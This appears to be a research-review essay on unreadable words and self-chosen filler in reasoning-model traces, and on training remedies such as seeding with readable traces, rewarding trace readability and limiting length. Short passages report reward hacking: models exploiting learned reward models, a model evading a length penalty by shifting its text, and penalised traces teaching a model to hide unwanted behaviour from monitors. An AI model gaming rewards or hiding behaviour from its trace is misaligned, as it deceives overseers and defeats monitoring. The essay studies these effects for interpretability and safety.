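Some traces contain ordinary words in an order that makes no sense. In a comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, Caleb Biddulph quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. There is no agreed explanation for such phrases.

These phrases might be useful to the model. It could give words private meanings to fit more information into each token, or use the words to steer what it writes next, as the gibberish strings in "What's the Magic Word?" did. Biddulph doubts that efficiency is the reason, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat the same word. He compares the phrases to the way a language drifts when nothing keeps it stable. The post itself makes the related point that shorthand-like traces may imitate human shorthand instead of being the most efficient notation for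 the model.

Another forum post, *A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT*, offers the untested guess that a strange word in a successful trace gets reinforced because every token in a response gets the same credit. The post adds that such words should spread faster late in training, when rewards are higher. That prediction leaves out the baseline, which rises with the average reward. A useless word can still spread by drift or as a side effect of other updates.

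More than one of these explanations can be true of the same phrase. A phrase can spread by accident and become useful later, because training continues with the phrase already in the model's text. Deleting such phrases and checking the answers would show whether the answers now depend on them, but not why the phrases first appeared.

### Strong preferences among useless tokens

Filler provides the clearest case of a preference without a lasting benefit. Baherwani and colleagues used outcome reward to train Qwen3-235B while it chose its own filler before each answer. In the prompt, they listed the kinds of filler the model could use and told it that it could encode its reasoning in their choice and order. For each problem, they sampled 32 responses and rewarded those with the right number.

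Unlike ordinary GRPO, their method gave credit only to the tokens from "Answer:" onwards. The filler got no direct credit, but the kinds of filler the model used still changed quickly. On multiplication, the model settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 steps. On arithmetic, its filler was still changing late in training. It also produced kinds of filler that weren't on the list, such as names of cities and shapes.

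The researchers point out that updates to the answer tokens also change how the network processes the filler before them. Because the same parameters produce both, an update meant for the answer can also alter the filler itself. The method does not directly select the filler that works best. After 114 steps of training on multiplication, the NATO alphabet lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, although it had raised the original model's accuracy by 2.9. Counting and dots had become the most helpful kinds of filler.

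Training did improve the model's multiplication, with or without filler. Without example problems or filler, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. In a test on 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when the experimenters supplied random numbers as filler, and 73.30% when it wrote the random numbers itself. Chance could easily produce differences this small.

Self-chosen filler improved results by about one percentage point when the model had eight attempts at each problem, and by little when it had one. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers internally, but acknowledge that more varied outputs would be enough to explain the result. Varied text before the answer could have this effect even if the network computes nothing useful there.

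Finetuning Qwen3-235B on filler written by Claude Opus 4.5 also failed to transfer the ability. Accuracy improved by the same amount with or without filler. The researchers had expected this, because any computation Opus 4.5 does over the filler happens in its hidden states and leaves no record in the tokens.

These experiments covered one model and two synthetic tasks, and a method that also credited the filler might do better. They do show that a habit can become strong during reward training without helping the model. The same caution applies to words such as "wait" in R1-Zero's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the sudden increase in "wait" after step 8,000 as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may account for part of the increase in "wait".

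### Starting from readable traces

One remedy is to train a model on good traces before reward training. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where both scores had fallen close to zero. They finetuned the model on traces from o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain each solution as if to a student. They then trained the finetuned model with outcome reward as before.

| Traces used first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
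|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without this step to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The finetuning covered only the traces, not the answers. The model apparently could not find a usable written method by itself, but a few dozen examples were enough for it to produce one that the reward could reinforce.

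DeepSeek took the same approach with R1, starting from thousands of traces in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included traces from R1-Zero that the developers had filtered and human annotators had corrected. The method therefore requires either human labour or a stronger model to imitate. It may also narrow what the model tries, which is why DeepSeek did not use it for R1-Zero.

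Training a model first on readable traces also does not guarantee that its traces will stay readable. The 7-billion-parameter model in the language test had learned from the same initial traces as R1, but it still began mixing languages when it was trained without the language reward.

### Rewarding the text itself

Developers can also reward the trace directly. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either score raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same, although three further runs with the CIR reward improved more slowly at first. Rewarding SR could have taught the model to copy the question into its trace, so they also measured sufficiency after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

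The extra reward takes more computation, since SR requires calls to a second model for every response and CIR requires repeated runs on shortened traces. It made the wording of traces less varied, and it didn't reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers. It also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid, so the trace with the wrong triangle could score well on both measures.

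Rewarding valid steps would address that problem, but it requires a reliable judge. A program can check an A* trace, but a person or another model has to assess the steps of an ordinary proof or plan. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models find ways to exploit them during long training and retraining the reward models is expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek used one to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek limited such rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. It also had the helpfulness model judge only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its safety reward covered the reasoning trace as well.

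Baherwani and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that penalising signs of unwanted behaviour in a trace can also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The trace then looks better but is less useful for monitoring the model.

### Limiting length

A limit on length removes text that doesn't increase the reward, but a model may get around the limit or lose text that it needs. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3-235B answered two questions in one response, with a penalty that depended on the second question's share of the reasoning. The model reduced that share by writing more about the first question, without shortening its reasoning about either.

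A fixed maximum length is harder to evade, but R1-Zero's accuracy jumped after its developers doubled the maximum, which suggests that the old limit had been holding it back. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Yu and colleagues found that longer traces tended to have higher CIR and SR, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.59. Length may not be the cause, since tasks that need written steps also produce longer traces. For tasks that don't need them, the comparison with immediate answers suggests training the model to answer without a trace, which would take less compute.
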